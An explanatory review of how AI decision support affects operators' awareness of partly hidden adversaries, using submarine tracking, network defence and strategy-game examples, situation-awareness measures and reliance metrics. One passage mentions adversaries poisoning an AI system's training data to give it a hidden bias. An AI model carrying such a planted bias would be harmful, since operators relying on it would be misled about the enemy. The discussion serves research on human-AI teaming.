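# How AI Decision Support Affects Situation Awareness of Partly Hidden Adversaries

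## Situation awareness when the adversary is partly hidden

In human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, situation awareness means knowing what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what will happen next. This is harder when an opponent is trying to hide. A submarine crew tries to locate another submarine, an intelligence analyst follows an armed force through scattered reports, and a network defender looks for an intruder among thousands of ordinary logins. Each of them is an operator, someone who must judge the adversary with the help of a system.

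AI decision support is software that gives a human operator estimates or advice and leaves the judgement to them. It estimates facts about the opponent that nobody has observed, so the operator's beliefs depend on the software as well as on the opponent.

### Three levels, and one contact

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American review of research on people working with AI, uses Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness. It has three levels: perception is noticing the elements of a situation, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is anticipating their near-future state. The review also cites Endsley's later count of 47 studies, some of them military, in which situation awareness predicted performance. That is a good reason to care about the concept, although the count does not show how many studies found no link.

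A submarine crew following a vessel it can only hear is dealing with a partly hidden adversary. American submarines rely mainly on passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2013) describes how a noise picked up by underwater microphones reaches the sonar operator as a swath of coherent signal against a random background. The usual plot shows bearing (compass direction) across the screen and time down it. New data appear at the top and push the older data down like a waterfall, as *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* explains. For this crew, perception means noticing the streak that the signal leaves on the plot, which might show a noise roughly to the north-east with its bearing drifting to the right.

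A submarine crew cannot observe a contact's range, course, speed or identity and has to infer them all. Submariners call the inference of range, course and speed target motion analysis. It is a hard mathematical problem even before psychology comes into it because, as Kirschenbaum and colleagues put it, the crew has two known quantities, bearing and time, and three unknown ones.

Listening longer does not reveal a contact's range while both vessels hold a steady course and speed. If *r* is the contact's position relative to the listening submarine and *v* is its relative velocity, then after a time *t* the contact lies in the direction of *r* + *vt*. Doubling both *r* and *v* leaves that direction unchanged, so a contact four miles away with a relative speed of six knots produces the same bearings as one eight miles away, moving the same way at twelve knots. The crew can tell the two apart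 by turning the submarine. The crew knows its own change of velocity, which does not double with the assumed range, so the two candidate tracks now predict different bearings and the crew can drop one. In practice the bearings are noisy, and the solutions take more than one turn and some time to converge. Limits on how fast an undersea contact is likely to travel also rule out some candidates, but range remains the largest unknown.

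Comprehension also includes knowing what the contact is. Crews classify vessels partly by sound, a process that *Classifying Vessels Using Broadband Sonar*, by McCabe, Baber and Stone, calls "inherently uncertain". A mistake can lead to a collision. A crew that has reached comprehension could say, for example, that the contact is a submarine about six miles away, heading south and apparently unaware that anyone is following it.

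Projection then means predicting the next twenty minutes, including whether the contact will cross ahead or come close enough to hear its follower. These predictions affect how long the crew can keep working on the solution, because waiting improves the estimate only up to a point. A crew that takes too long may give itself away or find that the other vessel has left the area.

One person seldom has all three levels of awareness. Aboard an American submarine, a sonar technician picks the contact out of the noise, another technician works on the motion analysis, and the officer of the deck manoeuvres the ship and decides when the solution is good enough to act on. Endsley defined team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their job requires. If the sonar technician has noticed a change in the sound but the officer who needs to know has not heard about it,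 the team lacks that awareness.

### Four forms of concealment

Hidden can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

Some facts about an adversary never reach a sensor. Passive sonar cannot detect a submarine that is lying still and silent, and a computer that keeps no logs gives a network defender no record of an intruder. In such cases the operator needs another sensor, or the same sensor somewhere else, because studying the existing display more closely will not reveal the missing fact.

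Other facts do reach a sensor but fit more than one explanation. An article published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association, illustrates the difference between experts and others with bearing rate, the rate at which a contact's bearing changes. A low bearing rate can mean that the contact is far away or that a nearby vessel is on a parallel course. A contact twelve miles off that crosses the line of sight at six knots changes bearing by about half a degree a minute, and so does one a mile off that crosses at half a knot. The US Navy trains its officers to think of the dangerous case, a contact close by on their own track, yet non-experts often assume that a contact is distant unless it lies on their own bow. They have the bearing rate on screen but don't look for a second explanation.

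Observations also become outdated. Suppose an aircraft sights a submarine that then dives and can travel at ten knots. After half an hour, the submarine may be anywhere within five miles of the sighting, an area of about 79 square miles. After an hour, the radius is ten miles and the area about 314 square miles. The search area grows with the square of the elapsed time, but the symbol on the operator's map may look as precise as it did at the sighting.

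Finally, the opponent can show the operator something false. Decoys imitate the sound of a submarine, and intruders log in with an employee's stolen password. The National Academies extend this point to information networks, where an adversary may shut down a trusted sensor, which people will probably notice, or quietly alter the data flowing into a system, which they may not. The adversary may also poison an AI system's training data, giving the system a bias that is hard to detect. Better sensors help little if the adversary controls what they pick up.

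A contact can be hidden in all four ways at once. For example, the crew may have an ambiguous bearing, no range, an hour-old report from an aircraft and a suspicion that the noise comes from a decoy.

### Why an opponent is more than an uncertain environment

Much of this difficulty would exist even without an enemy. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary outlet, describes undersea uncertainty as structural: temperature layers bend sound, background noise masks contacts, and passive sonar gives general directions and probabilities. These physical effects do not change in response to a listener, so a crew can measure how its sonar performs in given water and expect the result to hold in similar conditions.

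An opponent breaks that expectation by choosing what to show. In an invented example, a crew thinks a submarine is equally likely to be present or absent, then listens and hears nothing. If the crew would hear a submarine moving at normal speed four times in five, silence cuts the probability that one is there from 50 per cent to about 17. But if the opposing captain expects listeners and slows down, so that the crew would hear the submarine only one time in five, the same silence cuts the probability only to about 44 per cent. The crew cannot tell these cases apart from the recording. The right conclusion depends on what the captain decided to do, which may depend in turn on what the captain thinks the crew can hear.

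Looking for more information can also be risky. The turn that would reveal the contact's range takes time and may expose the submarine. An active sonar pulse would give the range at once but would also reveal the submarine to everyone in the area.

Tracking software has the same problem, because its estimates rest on assumptions about how the target behaves. In *Improving target tracking*, from Australia's defence research organisation, DST Group, the researcher Arulampalam observes that automatic tracking algorithms tend to fail when their assumptions do not match reality. Weather or sea noise can cause such a mismatch by chance, but an opponent that suspects it is being tracked has a motive to cause one deliberately, for instance by changing course when the tracker relies on a steady one.

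### Truth, estimate and belief

Evaluating whether AI support helps requires distinguishing the adversary's actual state (the ground truth), an automated or AI system's output about that state (the machine estimate), and what the operator thinks after considering that output and everything else (the operator's belief). Suppose a contact is three miles away, the software places it at six, and the officer, who distrusts the software a little, believes it is at four. The officer is off by one mile and the software by three. An officer who believed six would agree perfectly with the display but have poorer awareness of the enemy.

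Experienced submariners check the system's solution against their own estimate. Kirschenbaum and colleagues give the example of a submariner who might look at the solution and comment, "I think his range is closer." Their simulator recorded both the solutions and the true state of the scenario, so the researchers could tell how far off a solution was. At sea, nobody has such a record at the time, and the operator may never find out whether the solution or their own estimate was right.

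The operator also needs to be aware of the AI system itself. According to the National Academies, this awareness includes the system's current and projected performance, its status and the information it has. An officer can discount a track that rests on two old bearings, but only if they know what it rests on.

Machine outputs differ in how much of the operator's thinking they replace. A detection cue marks a place where something may be present, and a fused track joins reports from several sensors into one history of positions. A nowcast estimates the adversary's present state, including the parts nobody has observed, and a forecast estimates its future state or actions. A recommendation proposes what the operator should do. It relies on an estimate of the adversary, even when the display does not show it.

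Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed the usual way of sorting such functions, by the stage of work they automate. The four broad stages are information acquisition, information analysis, the selection of decisions and actions, and the implementation of actions. The five kinds of output fit this scheme roughly as follows.

| Machine output | In the submarine example | Stage of automation |
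|---|---|---|
| Detection cue | A marker on a faint streak in the sonar plot | Information acquisition |
| Fused track | One line of positions from sonar and an aircraft report | Information analysis |
| Nowcast | Probable range, course and identity at this moment | Information analysis |
| Forecast | Probable position in twenty minutes | Information analysis |
| Recommendation | A proposed turn to the west | Decision and action selection |

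The stages overlap somewhat, since a cue that depends on how a classifier labels a sound already contains some analysis. None of the five belongs to the last stage, in which the machine acts, as when security software cuts an infected computer off from the network. The stages also do not match Endsley's levels one to one, because they describe the machine's work and the levels describe a person's knowledge. A forecast relates to projection, but an operator can receive an excellent forecast without understanding why the contact should end up at the predicted position.

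The degree of automation rises as a machine takes on later parts of these stages and does more of each one. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes the work left to people and can add new demands for coordination. The best-known such concern is that people lose situation awareness when the degree of automation is high.

### What concealment does without AI

To judge how decision support affects an operator's situation awareness, we first need to know how concealment affects it on its own. *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance* (Loft, Morrell and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that varied how uncertain the locations of contacts were. The researchers name passive sonar and hostile deception as the reasons submariners face this uncertainty. In the first experiment, university students did a simulated track management task,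 keeping an up-to-date picture of the surrounding vessels. In the second, expert submariners worked in a real submarine combat system. The researchers measured situation awareness with SPAM, which involves questioning people while they work and timing their replies.

Greater uncertainty raised the students' workload and moderately impaired their awareness and performance. The awareness scores predicted some of the differences in performance that other measures left unexplained. Uncertainty did not affect the experts' awareness or the accuracy of the tactical picture they compiled.

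Expertise may protect people against concealment, but the two groups differed in equipment and setting as well as experience, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expertise. The lack of a measured effect also does not show that experts would cope with any amount of uncertainty, or with an opponent who was actively deceiving them.

The experts' delay in accepting questions also makes the finding of no effect on their awareness somewhat less secure. They took 20 seconds on average to accept a question, while students took 2.18. Experts who took longer to accept questions tended to have more accurate tactical pictures, perhaps because they were busy with the contacts. How quickly they answered after accepting a question was unrelated to accuracy. Loft and colleagues concluded that the delay was a problem for using the method in submarine control rooms. However, the accuracy of the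 tactical picture does not depend on the questions, and it did not decline either.

An AI aid that restores what students lose to uncertainty may have much less to restore among trained crews, though it could still change how those crews work. *Go Deeper, Go Deeper* studied submarine command teams covertly tracking a priority contact while keeping the submarine safe from everything else in the area. Which operators had the heavier load depended on how the team carried out the mission, and the researchers identified potential bottlenecks in the team. An aid that speeds up one post may therefore do little for the team if the bottleneck is at another.

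### Present use

Official and company announcements show where this kind of AI support is entering service, but they are poor evidence of how well operators understand their opponents with it. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired a command-post system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, for Allied Command Operations. Its stated uses include intelligence fusion, targeting and planning. The British Ministry of Defence said in December 2025 that its Atlantic Bastion programme would combine autonomous vessels and AI with warships and aircraft against undersea threats such as Russian submarines, but this is more a plan than a finished system. In network defence, Microsoft announced AI agents for Security Copilot in March 2025, including one that separates real attacks from false alarms in reports of suspected phishing emails.

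## Measuring what the operator knows when a machine is helping

An experimenter can ask an operator what they believe about a hidden opponent and, in a simulator, check the answer against the ground truth. Many measures of situation awareness are variations on this, differing in when the experimenter asks, whether the operator can still see the displays, and whether anyone checks the answer. An AI system complicates all of them, because a correct answer may show only that the operator has read the machine's estimate.

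The questions have to fit the job, because a test that asks about details a submarine officer doesn't need would penalise a good officer for ignoring them. Researchers therefore start with a goal-directed task analysis, in which they interview experienced people about their goals, the decisions they make and the information they need for each decision. Loft, Morrell and Huf (2013), in *Using the situation present assessment method to measure situation awareness*, did this with expert submariners and then tested people who had to decide whether to engage enemy vessels.

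### Three ways of asking

Mica Endsley published the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. In a SAGAT test, the operator runs a simulated mission. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blanks the screens. The operator answers questions from memory about the situation just before the stop, and then the simulation resumes. Afterwards the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's log and calculates the share that were correct, which is the score.

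Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used a procedure of this kind in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. They stopped a 24-minute flight simulation about every two minutes and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time, six for each level of awareness. Participants averaged 4.87 out of 6 per level, but guessing alone would average 3.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers questions while the simulation keeps running and the displays stay on. A signal indicates that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when they have a spare moment. The experimenter then times how long the operator takes to answer. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows exactly where to look, should reply sooner. Experimenters usually treat the delay before acceptance separately, as a sign of workload.

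In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate after the mission how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they could supply. The usual formula is understanding − (demand − supply). If an officer rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4, the score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If a quieter mission lowers demand to 3, the score doubles to 6, even though the officer's rating of understanding hasn't changed. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports a frequent criticism that SART largely measures workload. SART also misses confident mistakes, because an officer who has fallen for a decoy may still give their understanding the highest rating.

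The table gives invented questions about a hidden submarine. SART doesn't rate each level of situation awareness separately, so the last column is modeled on the Mission Awareness Rating Scale, a questionnaire for infantry missions that does.

| Level | SAGAT, screens blank | SPAM, screens visible, reply timed | Self-rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | On what bearing was the newest contact? | Which contact appeared most recently? | How well did you keep track of the contacts? |
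| Comprehension | Was it closing on you or moving away? | Which of the two northern contacts is closer? | How well did you understand what it was doing? |
| Projection | Was it going to cross ahead of you within ten minutes? | Which contact will reach the strait first? | How well could you anticipate its next move? |

### The submarine comparison

*Situation Awareness Measures for Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Loft, Bowden and colleagues, 2015) compared all three methods on one task. Participants watched a tactical display and a plot of sonar bearings over time, and tracked how contacts behaved relative to the participants' own vessel and to landmarks. They answered SAGAT or SPAM questions during each scenario, then filled in SART and the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The researchers then checked whether SAGAT and SPAM scores improved the prediction of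 performance over self-ratings of awareness and workload alone.

SAGAT and SPAM both predicted performance, but only SAGAT did so on all three scored tasks. SAGAT also marginally raised participants' reported workload, though their performance did not suffer. SPAM did not disrupt the task. The workload questionnaire predicted performance on some tasks, and the researchers' conclusion does not list SART among the measures that made a separate contribution to predicting performance.

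This makes it hard to choose a measure for tests at sea. Defence researchers had taken an interest in SPAM because it does not require them to pause a field exercise with real submarines, but it was the less complete predictor. The expert submariners were also slow to accept SPAM questions in the later control-room experiment, which is another reason for caution.

Answers about past events predicted performance better than answers about the present or future. This is plausible because the crew works out a contact's range from a history of bearings. Researchers testing an AI aid should probably ask operators about that history too, because software could easily keep it for them and leave them knowing only the contact's latest position.

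Evidence from other fields also favours factual questions over self-ratings. Green and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which SAGAT and SPAM were both reliable and predicted performance about equally well, while SART predicted it weakly. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, along with concerns about its usability. Endsley developed SAGAT and wrote some of the main analyses of it, so it helps that SAGAT did better than SPAM in the 2015 submarine comparison, which SPAM's developer, Francis Durso, co-authored.

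### Signs of awareness in the body

Researchers can't freeze a real patrol to ask questions, so they have looked for physiological signals that would track awareness without interrupting anyone. Smith and colleagues fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor, which recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. They trained statistical models to predict the answers to their freeze questions from these signals, then tested the models on held-back trials. On their scale, 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The models that combined all six sensors reached 0.21 for perception, 0.29 for comprehension, 0.34 for projection and 0.41 for the total.

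The signals therefore carry some information about awareness, but Smith and colleagues doubt it is enough yet for real-time use. The models' training data included trials from every participant, so the figures do not measure how well the method would work on a new operator.

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, used the same family of simulated flying tasks. Their index of engagement, computed from electrical brain activity, predicted SAGAT scores even after they controlled for workload, difficulty and performance. Blood oxygen in the brain, which they tracked with infrared light, did not correlate with awareness. Participants scored about half as well on SAGAT when they only monitored the automation as when they did the task themselves, and the electrical signals distinguished the two conditions with 76 per cent accuracy.

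A system of this kind might one day warn a supervisor that an operator has stopped paying attention. It would help much less against deception, because a sonar operator closely following a decoy may produce the same signals as one closely following the submarine.

### Does the concept explain anything?

All these methods assume that situation awareness is a real property of operators, which some researchers doubt. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that familiar labels like this seem to explain an event but only rename it. For example, an investigator might say that a crew lost track of a submarine because it lost situation awareness, when the only evidence that it lost situation awareness is that it lost track of the submarine. No finding could refute an explanation like that. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to break such labels down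 into more specific, observable processes.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situation awareness. They argued that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and self-report, and that it is distinct from performance. An operator may understand the situation well and still choose badly, or understand little and still succeed.

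The reply works for experiments that ask their questions before anyone knows the outcome. "Is the contact closing?" has a right answer however the mission ends. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, also found that awareness and performance differed. Without AI support, 35 people, most of them students, classified vessels on a simulated surveillance display as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting warning signs, and were right about 81 per cent of the time. On true-or-false questions about the same scenarios they averaged only 57 to 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50, so they could evidently apply the rule without retaining much of the scene.

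*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and task performance. This suggests that the two are distinct, since measures of the same thing should be more strongly associated.

Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still applies to accident reports, where nobody questioned the crew at the time and an investigator infers from the collision that awareness was missing. It also applies to measures that infer awareness from behaviour, such as how fast an operator reacts to a threat. When performance is the evidence of awareness, researchers cannot then use awareness to explain that performance.

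### Scoring a map of hidden positions

Yes-or-no questions are a crude way to measure awareness of a scattered opponent whose positions are mostly hidden. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes a measure of accuracy in metres instead. Kott and Milks created it for RAID, an American military research programme whose software estimated where enemy fighters were hiding in simulated urban battles. They used it to compare the software with human staffs, and the software's estimates were more accurate.

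The measure is adapted from circular error probable, a gunnery term for the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of the shots land. Kott and Milks draw a circle around every estimated enemy position and widen all the circles together until they cover half of the actual positions. The radius at that point is the error, so a smaller radius means more accurate estimates.

Suppose four enemy teams are hiding along a straight street, at 100, 250, 600 and 1,500 metres from one end. Estimate A puts teams at 130, 320 and 900 metres. The distances from each real team to the nearest estimated position are 30, 70, 280 and 600 metres. Circles with a radius of 70 metres cover two of the four teams, so A has an error of 70 metres. Estimate B puts teams at 190, 500 and 1,380 metres, which gives distances of 90, 60, 100 and 120 metres. Covering two teams takes a radius of 90 metres,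 so B scores worse than A.

A commander would probably prefer B, which is roughly right about every team, to A, which misses two of them by hundreds of metres. Kott and Milks acknowledge that their measure considers only the best half of an estimate, and that a threshold of 60 per cent could lead to significantly different conclusions. It would here, because covering at least 60 per cent of four teams means covering three, which takes 280 metres for A and only 100 for B. They also concede that the measure is not a true metric, which would give zero only when two things are identical. An estimate could score zero on their measure with half the enemy in the wrong place.

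The definition also doesn't penalise false positions. Someone who marked a team every 100 metres along the street would have a mark within 50 metres of every real team and score higher than both A and B, without any information about the enemy. A fair comparison requires A and B to mark a similar number of positions.

Researchers could apply the same measure to an operator's beliefs by having the operator mark suspected adversary positions on a blank map during a freeze. They could then compare that map with the ground truth and with the machine's estimate. An operator whose map is close to the machine's estimate but far from the truth has probably adopted the machine's error.

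### When the machine supplies the answers

Blanking the screens only partly prevents operators from repeating the machine's answer, because they may remember what it displayed. SPAM is even less effective at preventing this because the displays stay visible, so a fast reply may mean only that the operator knows where to find the machine's answer.

Take an invented test of 20 yes-or-no questions about a hidden opponent. The machine is right on 16 of them and wrong on 4.

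| | Machine right (16 questions) | Machine wrong (4 questions) | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator unaided | 9 (56%) | 3 (75%) | 12 (60%) |
| Operator aided | 16 (100%) | 1 (25%) | 17 (85%) |

The average score rises from 60 to 85 per cent with the machine's help, but this does not show that situation awareness has improved. Someone who copied every machine answer would score 16 out of 20 without knowing anything about the opponent, and the aided operator scores only 17. We can see what the operator knows independently only on the four questions the machine gets wrong, where the score falls from three to one. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the operator stopped examining the evidence or examined it, reached the right answer and then gave it up.

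The aid may still be worth having, depending on how often the machine is wrong. Let *e* be the fraction of questions the machine gets wrong, and assume that the operator's success rates in the table stay the same. The aided operator then gets 1 − 0.75*e* of the questions right, and the unaided operator gets 0.5625 + 0.1875*e*. These are equal when *e* is about 0.47. At the 20 per cent error rate in the example, the aided operator does much better. If an opponent made the machine err more than half the time, the same operator would do better without it, at least until they noticed and stopped trusting it.

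Researchers should therefore score operators separately for when the machine is right and when it is wrong. They also need many machine errors, since an operator who answers correctly on only one of four could just be unlucky. If the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, it takes 200 questions to collect 40 errors. Planting extra errors is quicker, but participants who notice them may trust the machine less than they would in real operations.

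The test also needs an unaided group that answers the same questions from the same raw data. Otherwise, a low score where the machine is wrong might mean only that those questions were hard. The comparison is particularly important for adversaries because, as Kott and Milks point out, the error in an estimate depends on the sensors and the enemy's skill at deception as well as on whoever makes the estimate. An error of 100 metres therefore means little until we know how well someone else did with the same reports.

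Schulze and colleagues collected their unaided results as a baseline for a later phase with an AI aid called Cognitive Shadow. The baseline shows that participants could use help identifying suspect vessels. They identified only 60 to 75 per cent of them, depending on the scenario, and when they made mistakes they tended to choose a less threatening category.

Some of the questions should be about things the machine does not show, so that the operator cannot copy the answers from the display. If the display gives a contact's position and identity, the experimenter can ask when a sensor last detected it, what else could explain the bearings, or which areas no sensor covers. Other questions should test the operator's awareness of the machine itself. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), an experiment on people working with a robot, used six questions at each freeze, three about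 the robot and three about the surroundings.

### Measures of reliance

A separate line of research measures what people do with a machine's advice. Appropriate reliance here means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In the usual experiment, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a similar sequence. Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, so these measures have rarely been tested with people like sonar operators.

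The 20-question test can illustrate the main measures if we treat the unaided answers as one operator's first answers and the aided answers as the same operator's final answers. On the questions the machine got wrong, the operator gave only one correct final answer, and the table assumes that the first answer to that question was also correct.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
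| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the machine's | 19 of 20 |
| Switch fraction | First answers that the operator changed to the machine's | 9 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | Cases of wrong advice that the operator accepted | 3 of 4 |
| Under-reliance | Cases of correct advice that the operator rejected | 0 of 16 |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers that the operator corrected after correct advice | 7 of 7 |
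| Relative self-reliance | Correct first answers that the operator kept despite wrong advice | 1 of 3 |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced the two relative measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They argued that the older counts mix reliance with coincidental agreement. The operator in the example agrees with the machine on all 16 questions it gets right, but had already answered nine of them correctly before seeing any advice. The relative measures leave out such cases.

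A numerical estimate, such as a contact's range, needs a different measure, called *weight of advice*. This is the change from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. If an officer first puts a contact at three miles, the machine estimates six and the officer settles on five, the weight is (5 − 3) / (6 − 3), or about 0.67. A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as the only common measure that extends to numerical estimates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) points out that it is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since the weight in this example is 0.67 whether the contact is actually at five miles, which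 makes the final estimate correct, or at three, which means the officer abandoned a correct first estimate.

"Appropriate reliance" can also be another name for the naive score. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) defines it as the chance that a decision matches correct advice or differs from incorrect advice, and acknowledges that this effectively represents accuracy. The operator above would again score 17 out of 20. Such a score can rise without people getting measurably better at catching the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from an AI that draws on several types of data, adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, which is not a reliable difference.

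Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for observing what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported reliance and how often participants followed the AI's recommendation, so the self-reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

Even a careful count of accepted errors does not show whether the operator was at fault. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo et al., 2024) separates the loss from following a machine too often or too seldom from the loss caused by being unable to tell its good advice from its bad. Suppose an operator scores 60 per cent alone and the machine scores 80 per cent. If the operator cannot tell when the machine is wrong, they should follow it every time, but the usual count would still record each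 of its errors as over-reliance. In the 20-question test, the unaided operator correctly answered three of the four questions the machine got wrong, so the evidence contained grounds for doubt. If an opponent has concealed every clue, an operator who accepts the wrong estimate may have made the best decision available.

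## How a machine estimates a hidden opponent, and how it compares with human staff

To know when to doubt a machine's estimate, an operator needs some idea of how the machine produced it. Most systems that track a hidden opponent repeat one cycle. They start with a prior belief, a probability for each place the opponent could be. A movement model then adjusts those probabilities for where the opponent may have gone since the last report. When new evidence arrives, the system raises the probability of places that fit it and lowers the others. This updated belief becomes the prior for the next cycle.

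### Updating a belief, sector by sector

Suppose an enemy unit is in one of four sectors, A, B, C or D, which lie in a row from west to east. The prior probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A drone that detects a unit 70 per cent of the time searches A and finds nothing.

This could happen in two ways. The unit may be in A and the drone missed it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or the unit may be somewhere else, with a probability of 0.6. The system divides by the total, 0.72, so that the new probabilities add up to one. A falls to 0.12 / 0.72, or 0.17, and B rises to 0.3 / 0.72, or 0.42. C becomes 0.28 and D 0.14. This calculation follows Bayes' rule, in which the new belief in a sector is the old belief multiplied by the chance of seeing this evidence if the unit were there, divided by the sum of the same product over all sectors.

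Sector B is now the most likely, although nobody has looked at it. But a display that shows only "B" is wrong 58 per cent of the time.

The machine next accounts for movement by assuming that in each period the unit has a 10 per cent chance of moving into each neighbouring sector. The probabilities then spread out a little, as they should when the last report gets older. If the drone now searches B and again finds nothing, C becomes the most likely sector.

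| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After the drone finds nothing in A | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| After one period of possible movement | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| After the drone finds nothing in B | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

On a display that marks only the most likely sector, the marker has moved from A to B to C. An operator could easily read this as a unit heading east, although nobody has seen anything. Showing the uncertainty would remove that impression.

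As with the silent submarine earlier, the estimate also depends on how well the opponent hides. If the drone would find a unit at A only one time in five, the empty search lowers the probability that the unit is there only to 0.35, and A remains the most likely place.

Real sensors also raise false alarms, which this example leaves out. Burns (2014), in *Integrated Cognitive-neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking (ICArUS)*, designed a test for an American intelligence research programme in which people judge whether and where an opponent will attack. In some of its worked solutions, intercepted signals indicate an attack 60 per cent of the time when one is coming and 20 per cent of the time when none is. A signal is three times as likely before an attack, so it should triple the odds of one. If an analyst puts the chance of attack at 25 per cent, a signal should raise it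 to 50 per cent and silence should lower it to about 14. Burns worked out the mathematically correct answers so that researchers could compare people's judgements with them. Researchers can then tell whether an analyst gave a signal too much weight, even if the attack happened.

### The movement model is a model of the opponent

An opponent chooses where to go, so the movement model has to include assumptions about how it chooses. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), the defender keeps a probability for each state the attacker might be in, given everything the defender has observed so far, and updates these probabilities at every step. The update assumes that the defender knows the attacker's strategy. If the attacker follows a different one, the defender could do the arithmetic correctly and still arrive at the wrong belief.

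Early programs for StarCraft, a strategy video game in which players see only the areas near their own forces, used simple models of movement. *STARDATA* (2017) describes two methods that researchers had used to estimate where an enemy unit went after a brief sighting. A Kalman filter keeps one best guess and an estimate of its error, which grows until the next sighting. A particle filter keeps many guesses, moves each one according to the movement model, and drops those that new evidence contradicts. If a unit could have gone either north or south around a hill, a particle filter can keep guesses on both sides, while a basic Kalman filter would put its best guess in the middle, on the hill.

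Facts about the whole opposing force can narrow the possibilities further. In Generals.io, an online war game, players cannot see most of the map, but a scoreboard shows the total size of each side's army. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that players can use these totals to work out the largest army the opponent could have at its base. Similarly, if a commander knows that the enemy has twenty teams and fifteen are in view, no more than five can be waiting in ambush.

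*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) compared software agents that predicted an opponent's next target with agents that had only a map of its probable positions. The agents competed with the opponent for goals in a partly hidden area. The map could replace the predictions when the agents could see much of the area, but when they could see little, those that predicted targets kept a lead of about 0.6 goals. Such a lead may not come from better information about the opponent. Where training was unstable, most or all of the advantage remained after the researchers blinded the part that modelled the opponent, so it had come from steadier training.

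### Estimators that learn from past games

Newer systems learn the whole cycle from examples. Developers take recorded games, where the full state is known afterwards, and give a neural network only what one player could see at the time. The network guesses the full state, and training adjusts it to reduce the error. *InfoChess* (2026) contrasts this approach with a much cruder one in a chess-like game with a hidden king. The simpler agents treat every square they cannot see as equally likely to hold the king, even squares too far away for it to have reached. The learned version uses the history of the board, and its developers trained it on the king's true positions.

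Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, called the task of estimating a hidden opponent "defogging" and trained networks to do it on a large collection of human StarCraft games. An existing StarCraft program won more often against several strong opponents when it was given the networks' predictions. This is good evidence that the predictions contained useful information, although a program rather than a person used them.

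Remembering past sightings accounts for many hidden units but also introduces errors. In the more than 33,000 professional games used in *DefogGAN* (2020), a player could see, on average, 54 per cent of all units at a given moment. Keeping every past sighting on the map raised this to 83 per cent, but some of those units had since moved, so the map also showed units where there were none.

Sanchez Hernandez, Connolly and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such a nowcast for military purposes in *AI techniques in Gaming for C2* (command and control), which the British defence ministry funded. They trained a network on 79,806 recorded games of StarCraft II to estimate how many enemy units of each type were in each cell of a 64 by 64 grid of the map. They measured accuracy by overlap, which is the area where predicted and actual positions coincide divided by the total area that either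 covers, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

| | Trained network | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden enemy units | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Hidden enemy mining sites | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Enemy units in plain view | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The best simple rule for estimating hidden units and mines was to assume that the enemy mirrors the player's own forces on the other side of the map. This rule scored 0.26, which shows that part of any such score comes from players doing similar things at similar times. For visible units (last row), a rule that copied what the player could already see was more accurate than the network, so an operator who watched only the nowcast would lose some information that the raw display contained.

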